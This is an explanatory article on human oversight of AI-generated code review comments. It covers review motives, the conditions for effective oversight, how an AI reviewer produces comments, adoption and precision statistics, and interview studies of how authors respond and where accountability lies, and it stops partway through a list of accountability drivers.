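# Human oversight of AI-generated code review comments in software teams

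## How code review works and what it means to oversee an AI reviewer

Code review is the practice in which software developers read a colleague's changes to a program before those changes become part of it. Lightweight review inside a dedicated tool has become normal in open-source projects and in industry. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google, drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes there. Colleagues used to write nearly all review comments, but AI reviewers now write many of them. An AI reviewer is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that reads a change and comments on it, and at some companies also approves or rejects it. A team that uses one must decide how people will supervise it and how they would notice if review as a whole had stopped being useful.

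### One pull request from start to finish

In an invented example, an online shop's discount codes keep working after their expiry date. Priya, a developer, writes a fix of about fifteen lines that makes the checkout compare a code's expiry date with the current time and refuse expired codes. She submits the fix as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the shared codebase, with a short description of what the fix does and why. Meta, the company behind Facebook, calls a pull request a "diff".

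Submitting the change starts automated tests, which are short programs that run the shop's software on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Priya has written a new test that tries to pay with last week's code and passes if the checkout refuses. All the tests pass, but they cover only the situations people thought of, which did not include time zones.

Next the tool notifies Tomas, a colleague Priya has picked as reviewer, and runs the AI reviewer. Within a few minutes the AI reviewer attaches a review comment to one line, warning that the new code reads the server's local clock while the database may hold expiry dates in UTC, the international reference time, so codes could expire some hours early or late. A review comment is any remark, from a person or an AI, on a change or on particular lines of it. Tomas reads the change an hour later and comments that the billing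 module already contains a function that checks expiry dates, which Priya could call instead of writing another.

Tomas now has to submit a decision. GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, offers three options, according to its *Pull request reviews*: comment (feedback without a verdict), approve, and request changes. Tomas requests changes. He could also have proposed the exact replacement lines, which an author can apply with a single click, according to GitHub's *Giving reviews*. The exchange stays in the PR's timeline, where the rest of the team can follow it. Priya asks the colleague who runs the database and learns that the dates are in UTC. She switches to the billing function, which handles time zones properly, and submits the revised version, and the tests run again.

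Tomas approves the PR. An approval is a reviewer's recorded decision that a change may be merged, or made part of the shared codebase. Many teams configure the tool to block merges without an approval. An approval covers the code as the reviewer read it, so the reviewer can withdraw it if the PR later changes significantly. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that the PR then needs a new review.

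### What review is for

The AI reviewer's comment on Priya's PR was about a possible defect, while Tomas's was about a tidier way to write the code. Comments about tidiness are more common. The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 people doing reviews, sorted 570 review comments into categories, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The kind of review they studied is an informal descendant of the code inspection, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Michael Fagan formalised code inspection in 1976.

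When Bacchelli and Bird asked programmers why they reviewed code, 44% ranked finding defects first and 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning better readability, more consistency and the removal of unused code. Fewer ranked finding a better solution (17%), team awareness (9%), knowledge transfer (8%) or shared ownership of the code (6%) first. The shares total more than 100%, so some people must have ranked several motives equally.

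The discount-code case shows the less familiar motives for code review. Knowledge passes in both directions, as Priya learns that the billing function exists and Tomas learns how discount codes work. Colleagues who glance at the timeline become aware that the checkout has changed. One Microsoft developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed had added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer to create this awareness. Two people can now repair the checkout instead of one. A manager in the survey described this as grooming "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understand.

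The comments did not match the stated motives well. Of the 570 comments, 29% were about code improvements and only 14% were about defects. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, and just five concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this gap to the difficulty of understanding the code. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Easy comments can take the place of harder ones. One senior developer recalled reviews in which somebody commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

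The study covers one company more than a decade ago, and its evidence is weakest for the social benefits. Only 12 of the 570 comments were plainly about passing on knowledge. Bacchelli and Bird write that awareness and learning "leave little trace" in written discussions, so the evidence for them comes from what people reported. That weakness has become more important with AI. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) points out that fully automated review would look inevitable if finding defects were the whole purpose, but much less so if teams also relied on review to spread an understanding of the system and to teach junior engineers.

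Researchers call a practice socio-technical when it consists of people, their relations and their tools, so that changing one part changes the others. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to code review because it involves collaboration, human judgement and emotion throughout. Suppose that next month Priya's team gives the AI reviewer access to the entire codebase, and on the next PR it points to the billing function before Tomas has opened the page. The comment is as good as his. But the new setting also has effects that nobody on the team chose: the author no longer discovers that Tomas is the person to ask about billing, Tomas has less reason to remember how the module works, and he loses a small chance of social validation, the recognition of competence that engineers seek from their peers.

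### What human oversight requires

Human oversight of an AI reviewer means that people are able and willing to understand, question, correct and overrule what it writes or decides, and do so when needed. Listing a person as a reviewer is not enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same point about AI systems in general in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight.

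*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account of the difference. It starts from a looser definition of oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. Sterz and colleagues take reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective, which together are also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Their reasoning is that people can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they are able to carry that action out, they know about the risk and the remedy, and they want to apply it.

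Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument about high-risk systems, such as those the European Union's AI Act regulates, and do not test it with an experiment. Applying it to code review is an analogy, but a close one, as Tomas's position shows when he sees the time-zone comment.

*Causal power* is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. Tomas has it if he can set the AI comment aside, insist on it, or hold up the merge. He lacks it if the system has already approved and merged the PR by the time he reads it, or if authors on his team habitually merge over objections. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where people only seem to have influence, such as a broken stop button. Losing a real choice may also affect how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved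 a drone crash, compared people who had a meaningful choice with people who had none. Those without one saw less of a connection between themselves and the crash and felt that they knew less, though they may not actually have known less.

*Epistemic access* is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". Tomas needs to know, or be able to find out, whether the database uses UTC, what would happen to customers if the comment were wrong, and roughly how much of the codebase the AI reviewer had in view. His knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but he needs enough to notice what the AI reviewer left out. Its one comment did not mention the billing function, so a reviewer who took that comment for a complete list of problems would have let the duplicate code through.

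*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Tomas faces the same problem when he reaches his thirtieth PR of the day, after the AI's comments were right on the first twenty-nine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to stop looking for problems it doesn't flag, threatens both his self-control and his epistemic access. An AI reviewer that is usually right makes this worse, because it is then rational to focus on other things.

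*Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role. Tomas should want to keep harmful changes out, with due regard for Priya's time and the shop's customers. His other duties can conflict with this. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to guard against unfair selection while inviting only the candidates who look best. A reviewer whose manager counts merged PRs faces a similar conflict. Accountability may make overseers more attentive, but those who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it. A team runs that risk if it requires a written reason for every AI comment dismissed but none for those accepted. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which discusses the same four conditions, concedes that designers cannot keep out people with conflicting interests, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting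 intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a company names Tomas as the accountable approver but allows him four minutes per PR and no chance to learn the discount system, then on this account he is not fully morally responsible for what he approves, even if he is recorded as the approver. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Fixing a typing error on a help page needs less effective oversight than a change to payments.

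A team that meets these conditions can later stop meeting them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that extended use of automated systems erodes the skill and vigilance that supervision depends on. Their position paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, and much of its evidence comes from outside programming. If they are right, a reviewer may become worse at judging AI comments over the course of a year, and the team won't be able to see the decline in any single PR.

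### The comment, the change and the practice

People who oversee an AI reviewer have three things to judge. The first is whether a single comment is right and worth acting on. Tomas can judge that in minutes by looking at the code and asking about the database. The second is whether the change should merge, which requires him to consider everything in the PR, including the lines nobody commented on. The time-zone comment could be correct and the PR still a mistake, for example if the marketing department had promised customers a week's grace after expiry. The third is whether the review practice still finds defects, improves code, spreads knowledge, keeps the team aware and gives the code more than one owner. Nobody can judge that from one PR. It takes months of records and conversations, and usually no one is assigned to do it.

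A team can oversee AI review comments well and still have an unhealthy review practice. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged PRs using AI. The number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its former size. The share of PRs reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not increase as a share of all PRs.

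He and colleagues did not measure whether the AI comments were correct. The steady revert rate is some sign that the changes were sound, although they caution that it misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. But even if every comment was correct, and PR authors considered each one carefully and fixed what needed fixing, this would not ensure that people understood the code. By the end, roughly a third of PRs were going through without any review by a colleague, so a second person need not have learned how that code works. The author may also know it only in outline, since by then the company labelled about 90% of its PRs as written by AI.

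The fall in the share of PRs with a human comment may matter less than it seems. Total volume roughly tripled, so the number of PRs with a human comment probably rose, and engineers may be exchanging more remarks than before. People also learn from code they read and approve without commenting, which no log records. This argument is weaker for shared ownership, which depends on how much of the codebase a second person knows, because the unreviewed part was growing.

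Developers' survey answers suggest a similar split at another company. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational, 93% of whom had seen an AI review bot comment on PRs they review. Of those who answered questions about how they respond to AI comments, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Oversight of comments needs this habit, though developers who check a comment can still misjudge it. In another part of the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Opinion was almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

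## How an AI reviewer produces comments, and how often they are useful

Most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues check AI comments before acting on them. How much work this takes depends on how many comments there are and how many are right. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's comments that are correct and worth acting on, and when it is low, people waste time reading the rest. Recall is the share of the real problems in the code that the reviewer finds. The problems it misses stay in the code unless a person finds them.

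### From the trigger to the posted comment

Code Review is an AI reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic announced it in March 2026 in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and the product's documentation, *Code Review*, describes how a review runs. The reviewer comments on pull requests but does not approve them, unlike the AI reviewers at some other companies.

For each repository (the store that holds a project's code), the team chooses whether Code Review runs once when someone opens a PR, after every push (each upload of new edits), or only when a person requests it in a comment. Running it after every push can catch mistakes in the author's fixes, but each run costs $15–25 on average and may produce repetitive comments. A developer at Beko, a home appliance company, complained that comments after the initial review "often become redundant and unhelpful". *Automated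 Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied Beko's AI reviewer, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and found that some of its comments arrived only after the PR had closed. The same could happen with Code Review, which takes about 20 minutes on average. If a run fails, Code Review shows the error in the PR's list of checks but does not try again or block the merge, so a PR may have no AI comments because the AI never finished reviewing it.

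Next the system gathers the material the model will read, which at a minimum is the changed code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools that run as GitHub Actions, scripts that GitHub starts automatically. Five gave the model only the changed code, and the others added information such as the PR's title and description. A tool that reads only Priya's fifteen lines cannot find the billing function that Tomas pointed out. Anthropic's agents read the change in the context of the full codebase. OpenAI reports that precision and recall improved when it let its reviewer search the whole repository and run code. In a talk about the same work, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) also rated repository-wide context well above reading the changes alone.

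Even the full codebase leaves out what people agreed elsewhere, such as the marketing department's promise of a week's grace on discount codes. Teams can supply some of this in REVIEW.md, a file of standing instructions that Code Review passes to every agent. Anthropic warns, however, that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most. Missing context also affects judgements of style. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models compared 146 pieces of code with tidied versions, without the explanations that normally accompany a change. The models agreed with human reviewers in 91.8% and 82.9% of cases. But the humans had preferred the tidied version every time, so a model that always picked the newer code would have scored 100%. The paper attributes the disagreements to missing context, overgeneralisation and reliance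 on surface features of style.

With the context in place, several agents search the change in parallel, each for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. By default they look for bugs that would break a running product and leave out formatting and missing tests. They can miss defects, but recall is hard to measure because somebody has to know about the defects that the AI did not report. The closest figure to recall comes from a blog post, *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark it describes scores review agents by running tests instead of comparing their wording with a human reviewer's. Four agents together passed only 41.5% of the tests, although 84% of their comments were useful. The post attributes the low pass rate to a mismatch in what the agents look at. If so, most of their comments are worth reading, but a team can't rely on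 them to report every defect.

AI reviewers also raise many points that people do not. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that 1,189 of 1,290 ChatGPT comments matched nothing a human reviewer had written about the same change. Some of the unmatched comments were too generic to act on. The researchers could not judge the relevance of others because they did not work on the projects, so they could not tell whether these comments were false alarms or real problems that the human reviewers had missed.

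A verification step is then meant to remove the false alarms. Anthropic's system checks each candidate against the actual behaviour of the code and drops those that fail. A team can make this check stricter, for example by requiring claims about behaviour to cite a file and line rather than rely on a name. Verifying the comment about Priya's time zones would mean finding where the shop sets the time zone of its stored dates. The step can miss a false alarm if the verifying agent makes the same wrong assumption as the searching agent, and it can discard a real defect if the evidence lies outside the repository. People can correct a false alarm when they read it, but they never see a true finding that the system discarded. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted losing some true findings and favoured precision over recall to keep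 developers' trust.

Code Review merges duplicates and ranks the remaining comments by severity. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was in the codebase before the PR. The default levels suit production code, so a team working on documentation or a prototype may get too many "Important" labels unless it redefines the levels. Minor comments can also make serious ones harder to notice. Anthropic suggests capping minor comments, for example at five per review, and suppressing new ones after the first round, so that style comments alone do not take a one-line fix to a seventh round.

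Finally, the system posts each finding on the line it concerns, with a summary and an expandable explanation of how it checked the problem. If the author pushes edits during the run and that line no longer exists, Code Review moves the finding to the body of the review, where someone who reads only the line comments will miss it. If the run finds nothing, the PR shows that the system detected no issues, and a hurried reader may take this as proof that there are none. Replying to a comment does not prompt the system to respond, so the author cannot argue with it as Priya could with Tomas. The author can only change the code, ignore the comment, or rate it with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic uses these ratings to tune the reviewer.

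### What Anthropic reports from its own use

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all of its own PRs. The share of PRs that received substantive review comments was 16% before it did so and 54% in March 2026. Code Review reported findings on 84% of PRs that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of PRs under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The announcement still had the same figures in late October 2026.

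Anthropic also describes two bugs that the system found. One was in a routine-looking, one-line change to a production service that would have broken authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it on their own. The other was in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, where a type mismatch was silently wiping a store of encryption keys at every sync. That bug was older than the PR and was in neighbouring code, where a human reviewer would have had little reason to look.

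The cases show that the system can find serious defects that people miss, but not how often it does. Far more PRs now get substantive comments (54%, up from 16%), but Anthropic does not define "substantive", and the share would also rise if the AI reviewer simply wrote more comments. The larger number of findings on large PRs is just as ambiguous, because long changes contain more bugs but also give an AI reviewer more lines to flag wrongly. A company describing its own product also has reason to choose flattering examples.

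### How often developers act on AI comments

Independent researchers have mostly measured whether the author changes the code after a comment. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025, each about a particular block of changed code. AI agents began 155,397 of them, and people began the rest. Over 95% of the AI comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on code written by people were questions aimed at understanding it, and another 4–6% shared knowledge.

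Many of the comments included a code suggestion (exact replacement lines). Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the PR merged, a later edit changed the exact line, the new code resembled the suggestion more than it resembled the old code, and nobody reversed the edit. By this test, PR authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people, or roughly 14,600 and 14,500 suggestions respectively. They also had to read or skip about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people.

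Differences in topic do not explain the gap. Among suggestions that fixed defects, developers adopted 16.7% of those from AI agents and 53.7% of those from people. To find the reasons, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem another way, so the comment was useful even though the suggestion was not adopted. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. These shares may not hold for all unadopted suggestions, since at least 85% of the conversations started by AI agents ended with the agent's first comment.

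Zhong and colleagues also measured the code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. AI suggestions added 0.24 lines on average and human ones 0.09. AI suggestions raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code, by 0.044 on average, while human ones lowered it by 0.063. These differences are tiny for any one suggestion but could add up over thousands. They do not prove that AI suggestions make code worse, because more than a third of AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with about 2% of human ones, and a typical defect fix, such as a check for a missing value, adds both lines and a path. Results also differed between products, and suggestions from one, Greptile, reduced complexity.

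The form of a comment affects whether developers act on it. Sun and colleagues compared 4,486 AI comments with 1,166 human ones from the same 51 repositories, using language models to judge whether later edits addressed each comment. By this measure, developers addressed 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from each of the four AI tools. The rate for the AI tools depended heavily on where they placed their comments. Two tools commented on whole files, leaving developers to work out which lines they meant, and developers addressed at most 4.2% of their comments. The other two commented on specific blocks of code and reached 6.5% and 19.2%. About 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion. Developers more often addressed comments that were short, contained code or came from a review someone had requested, although people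 who request a review are probably more willing to act on it. The tools ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. Precise placement should still help with newer models, because it saves developers the work of finding the relevant lines.

How often developers act on a comment also depends on its subject. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 4,000 AI comments from June and July 2025 at Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams. They counted a comment as resolved if a later edit changed the exact line it was on. By this measure, developers resolved 43.3% of comments about readability, 41.9% about bugs, 36.2% about maintainability and 28.6% about design. Goldman and colleagues suggest that design comments require deeper understanding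 and broader changes. The measure probably also understates the rate for design, since a developer can act on a design comment by editing a different file. It also counts edits unrelated to the comment, which is why Zhong and colleagues added the comparison with the suggested code.

In a trial at Beko studied by Cihan and colleagues, the company required developers to label every review comment on their PRs. On merged PRs, they labelled 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments "Resolved", meaning that they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "Won't fix", meaning that the comment was faulty or impossible to implement. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" where another label applied. The average time to close a PR rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the AI reviewer was introduced, though in one of the three projects it fell by about half.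 The average number of human comments per PR barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.28, while the AI reviewer added an average of 3.65, so in this trial AI comments mostly added to human comments rather than replacing them.

Poor comments might also lead people to abandon PRs. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined PRs that had received comments but no formal verdict, in repositories with AI-generated code. Where only AI reviewers had commented, 45.2% of 281 PRs merged, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 PRs where only people had. For the 98 PRs that had only AI comments and closed without merging, the paper also reports a signal ratio, which is the share of comments that raised issues such as crashes, security holes or performance problems. The researchers searched for keywords and then checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 PRs, at most 30%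 of the comments counted as signal.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that many AI comments on these abandoned PRs dealt with nothing they considered important. Their evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that noise contributes substantially to abandonment. They did not calculate the ratio for the 127 AI-only PRs that merged, which may have been just as noisy. Lack of interest could also explain the abandonment, since a PR that nobody wants is unlikely to attract human comments and likely to be closed.

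### Why "under 1% incorrect" and "16.6% adopted" can both be true

A single team could report both Anthropic's figure and the one from Zhong and colleagues, even though the two seem to describe products of very different quality. Suppose an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments. Developers adopt 166, mark 9 as incorrect and don't respond to the other 825. The adoption rate is 16.6% and the share marked incorrect is 0.9%. The 825 may include correct comments that were too trivial to act on, comments whose problem someone fixed in another way, and wrong comments that nobody marked.

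Anthropic does not publish the share of findings that engineers rate, and that share matters a great deal. Google's experience suggests that most findings could go unrated. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), which describes Google's AutoCommenter, reports that developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of its comments in the review tool. If Anthropic's engineers rated findings at the same rate, 1% of all findings would be 10% of the rated ones.

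The settings also differ. Anthropic's engineers use their employer's own product on code that the product reads in full, and Anthropic's figure covers bug findings. Zhong and colleagues studied many products across open-source projects, counted only replacement code, and treated every suggestion in an unmerged PR as not adopted, even if it was right. Some of the gap between 1% and 16.6% may reflect real differences in quality, but the two figures are not enough to tell how much.

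Reported usefulness also depends heavily on how it is measured. According to Trębacz, OpenAI's developers reacted positively to its reviewer over 80% of the time, while ZenML reports that authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments by three AI agents, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, in open-source Python projects. It counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful, more than four times the adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found in a similar setting. The main criterion for counting a comment as useful was that a person had marked the conversation as resolved, which people can do without changing anything.

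A review conversation can be closed while the problem it raised remains in the code or later returns. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the developer reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated although the fault remains. A later edit blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. Another edit fixes the function, but a change elsewhere in the code then brings the fault back. Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind with 441 reported problems. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. This shows that a changed line is weak evidence of a repair, but the figure does not estimate how often this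 happens in real projects, because the histories were designed to include such cases.

None of these figures directly measures precision, the share of comments that are correct and worth acting on, because that requires someone to examine and judge the comments. The adoption rate understates precision when developers ignore good advice or fix the problem differently, and overstates it when they accept bad advice without checking. The share of comments marked incorrect is only a minimum for the error rate, assuming the marks are right.

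### What a warning is worth when serious defects are rare

Precision also depends on the code the AI reviewer reads. For example, a team might have 200 PRs, of which 30 contain a serious defect. If its AI reviewer flags 70% of the defective PRs (21) and mistakenly flags 10% of the clean ones (17), 21 of the 38 flags are right, so precision is 55%.

Now suppose a second team uses the same AI reviewer on 200 PRs, of which only 5 are defective. On average, the reviewer would flag 3.5 of the defective PRs and 19.5 of the 195 clean ones. Precision falls to about 15%, although the reviewer is as good as before, because there are far fewer defects to find and about the same number of false alarms. The table adds the assumption that a person takes ten minutes to check a flag.

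| | 30 of 200 PRs defective | 5 of 200 PRs defective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 21 | 3.5 |
| False alarms | 17 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 55% | 15% |
| Total checking time | 6 h 20 min | 3 h 50 min |
| Checking time per defect found | 18 min | 66 min |
| Defective PRs without a flag | 9 | 1.5 |

The second team spends less time on flags in total but almost four times as much per defect found, and about six in seven of its flags are false alarms. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a defect would do. An hour is well spent finding a fault that would charge customers twice, but it is a long time to spend on a misplaced button. A team can also move from the first column to the second by improving its own code, which will make the AI reviewer seem to get worse.

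The example shows why a verification step is valuable when defects are rare. If verification cut false alarms from 10% to 2% of clean PRs without losing any real defects, the second team would get about 7.4 flags, 47% of them correct, and would need about 21 minutes of checking per defect found. If verification also lowered recall from 70% to 50%, precision would still be about 39%, but the expected number of missed defects would rise from 1.5 to 2.5.

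Reviewers also need time for the PRs without a flag. In the first team, 162 PRs have no flag, and 9 of them (one in 18) are defective. Someone who reads only the flagged PRs will let all 9 through, however carefully they check each flag.

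## How authors respond to colleagues and to AI, and what happens to accountability

Logs of review conversations can show how often authors act on a comment, but not how they feel when they read it or whom they think they have to answer to. Most of the detailed evidence on these questions comes from two interview projects led by Adam Alami. One was about how engineers respond to criticism from colleagues and from AI. The other was about accountability, the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's decisions to others.

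### Criticism from a colleague

For the project on criticism, the researchers recruited 20 engineers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each engineer submitted their own code, and two or three of the others reviewed it in writing. In September 2024, an interviewer asked each engineer about those reviews and then showed them a review of the same code by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *Human and Machine* (Alami and Ernst, 2025) reported the first results. Fifteen of the engineers came back in August 2025 to discuss a second GPT-4o review, and Alami and colleagues used both rounds to model how an author gets from a first reaction to a decision.

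The model starts with emotion, because several engineers had received reviews they called harsh, brutal or horrible. Thirteen of the 20 dealt with such criticism through dialogue, asking the reviewer what they meant, preferably one-to-one. Eleven reframed it, reading the comment as help with the code and ignoring the tone. One senior engineer reminds herself that a comment is about a mistake or a gap in her knowledge and is not an attack on her. Two engineers practised avoidance before the review started. One said everyone on his team knows which two colleagues are extremely picky, so people ask somebody else to review their code. Two became defensive and argued for their original code instead of trying to understand the objection. Some engineers combined these strategies, for example by reframing a comment and then talking to the reviewer.

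Reviewers do not always know how they come across. Two engineers separately described the same reviewer's comments as brutal or harsh. That reviewer said that when a comment she receives feels like a jab, she makes herself believe the critic means well, because otherwise she would get very hurt.

Authors also adjust their responses to suit their relationship with the reviewer and the team's norms. Some hold back because the reviewer is a friend as well as a colleague. Others feel they owe a constructive answer to anyone who has spent time on their code. Their responses also depend on whether people on the team can push back without being punished. Authors compare themselves with their reviewers too. One engineer felt ashamed of the review he had written for a colleague when he saw how much better hers was.

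In resolution, the last part of the model, the author judges whether each comment makes sense, weighs it against their own reasons for writing the code that way, and then edits the code, replies or does nothing. One engineer always fixes plain errors but explains his thinking when he disagrees with a suggestion, since the reviewer could not have known it. Some authors decide everything on their own, some negotiate with the reviewer, and a few take a disagreement to the team. One engineer's team votes if two colleagues cannot agree, because the whole team has to maintain the code. If the outcome applies more widely, they add it to their guidelines.

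Alami and colleagues describe solitary decisions as fast, negotiated ones as slower and team decisions as the slowest. This is plausible, but they inferred the pace from the strategies people described and did not time anyone. They rated one engineer as fast because that person preferred reframing, so the pattern partly results from how they assigned the ratings.

The engineers were also anonymous strangers to one another, and nothing in the reviews could affect their jobs. This could bias the results in either direction. Criticism from a stranger may hurt less because the author will never meet the reviewer, or more because there is no friendship to soften it. One engineer said a review is easier to digest when she knows the reviewer cares about her. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial setting may also explain why nobody withdrew from the process by ignoring comments or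 delaying a reply.

### Why AI feedback hurt less and took more effort

GPT-4o's feedback was always polite, so the engineers had no hostile tone to reinterpret and no difficult reviewer to avoid. One said he would not have to worry about upsetting anyone with ChatGPT, whereas he would choose his words carefully with a person to keep a discussion from turning into an argument. Another found people emotionally taxing and liked being told only how to resolve the issue.

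The first GPT-4o reviews took effort to read. The researchers had told the model that it was an expert in the programming language and asked for a thorough review, but hadn't said who would read it. The model wrote long reviews that praised the code, explained to authors what their own code did, and raised problems that were not problems in context. A senior engineer only wanted to know whether anything needed fixing. Another engineer found useful feedback but had to pick it out from a lot of bloat.

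A human reviewer does much of this filtering before writing anything. Tomas knows that Priya understands her own fifteen lines, so he does not describe them to her, and he mentions the billing function because he guesses she has not seen it. When a model does not filter its comments, the author has to read every point and decide which ones matter.

For the second round, Alami and colleagues redesigned the prompt. They tried several techniques on six of the code samples and chose a combination that gave the model the role of a senior engineer and listed requirements for format, tone, purpose and mental effort. They filled in these requirements for each participant from the preferences that person had expressed a year earlier. An engineer who disliked long explanations might get a short list of errors in a professional tone, while one who wanted to learn would also get the reasons.

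Most of the 15 engineers preferred the new reviews, which they found shorter and easier to read. But one engineer wanted more detail, and another disliked the emojis and thought the section on best practices was too short. Many said they would be more willing to act on this kind of feedback, but only if it was correct and suited the code.

This is good evidence that length and layout caused much of the extra effort, but weaker evidence that authors would adopt more suggestions. The engineers compared the new review with one they had already criticised, and their interviewer was a member of the team that had redesigned it. They also reported what they would do, but did not edit any code. The new prompt gave GPT-4o no additional knowledge of the codebase. Authors still had to check whether each comment was correct, and tidy presentation could make a wrong comment easier to accept.

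### Why decisions became solitary

When the engineers discussed GPT-4o's comments, they mostly described deciding alone. They no longer had the usual reasons to talk to a colleague, such as finding out what the reviewer intended, protecting the relationship or reciprocating the reviewer's effort. One engineer said that everyone on a team is accountable, but that if he used ChatGPT for a task and things went wrong, he would have "no one to blame but myself". Another always cross-checks what ChatGPT tells her before acting on it. Alami and colleagues conclude that accountability had changed from something peers enforce into a matter of personal responsibility and professional standards.

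They also warn that decisions made alone can drift from what the team has agreed. Suppose the AI reviewer flags the time-zone problem and Priya fixes it by converting the dates inside the checkout. The fix works, but the team may prefer to convert all dates in one place. If she had discussed it with Tomas, he might have told her so, or they might have discovered that the team had no rule and needed one.

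However, the interview set-up made solitude likely, because the engineers looked at GPT-4o's review in a private conversation where no colleague could read it or reply. On a real PR, colleagues can see both the AI's comment and what the engineer did about it. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what happens when AI replaces colleagues than about what happens when it joins them. The engineers also knew which review came from GPT-4o, and discussed the human reviews first. Some of their reactions may have been to the label rather than to the review itself, and the researchers had no blind comparison to separate these effects.

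### How accountability comes to be shared

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, asked why engineers feel answerable for the quality of their code in the first place. They analysed interviews with 16 engineers from October 2023 and January 2024, 12 of which came from an earlier study, and identified four internal drivers:

- *Personal standards* are goals that engineers set for themselves, often above what the team requires. One engineer wants her code to be perfect and feels bad if anyone calls it subpar.
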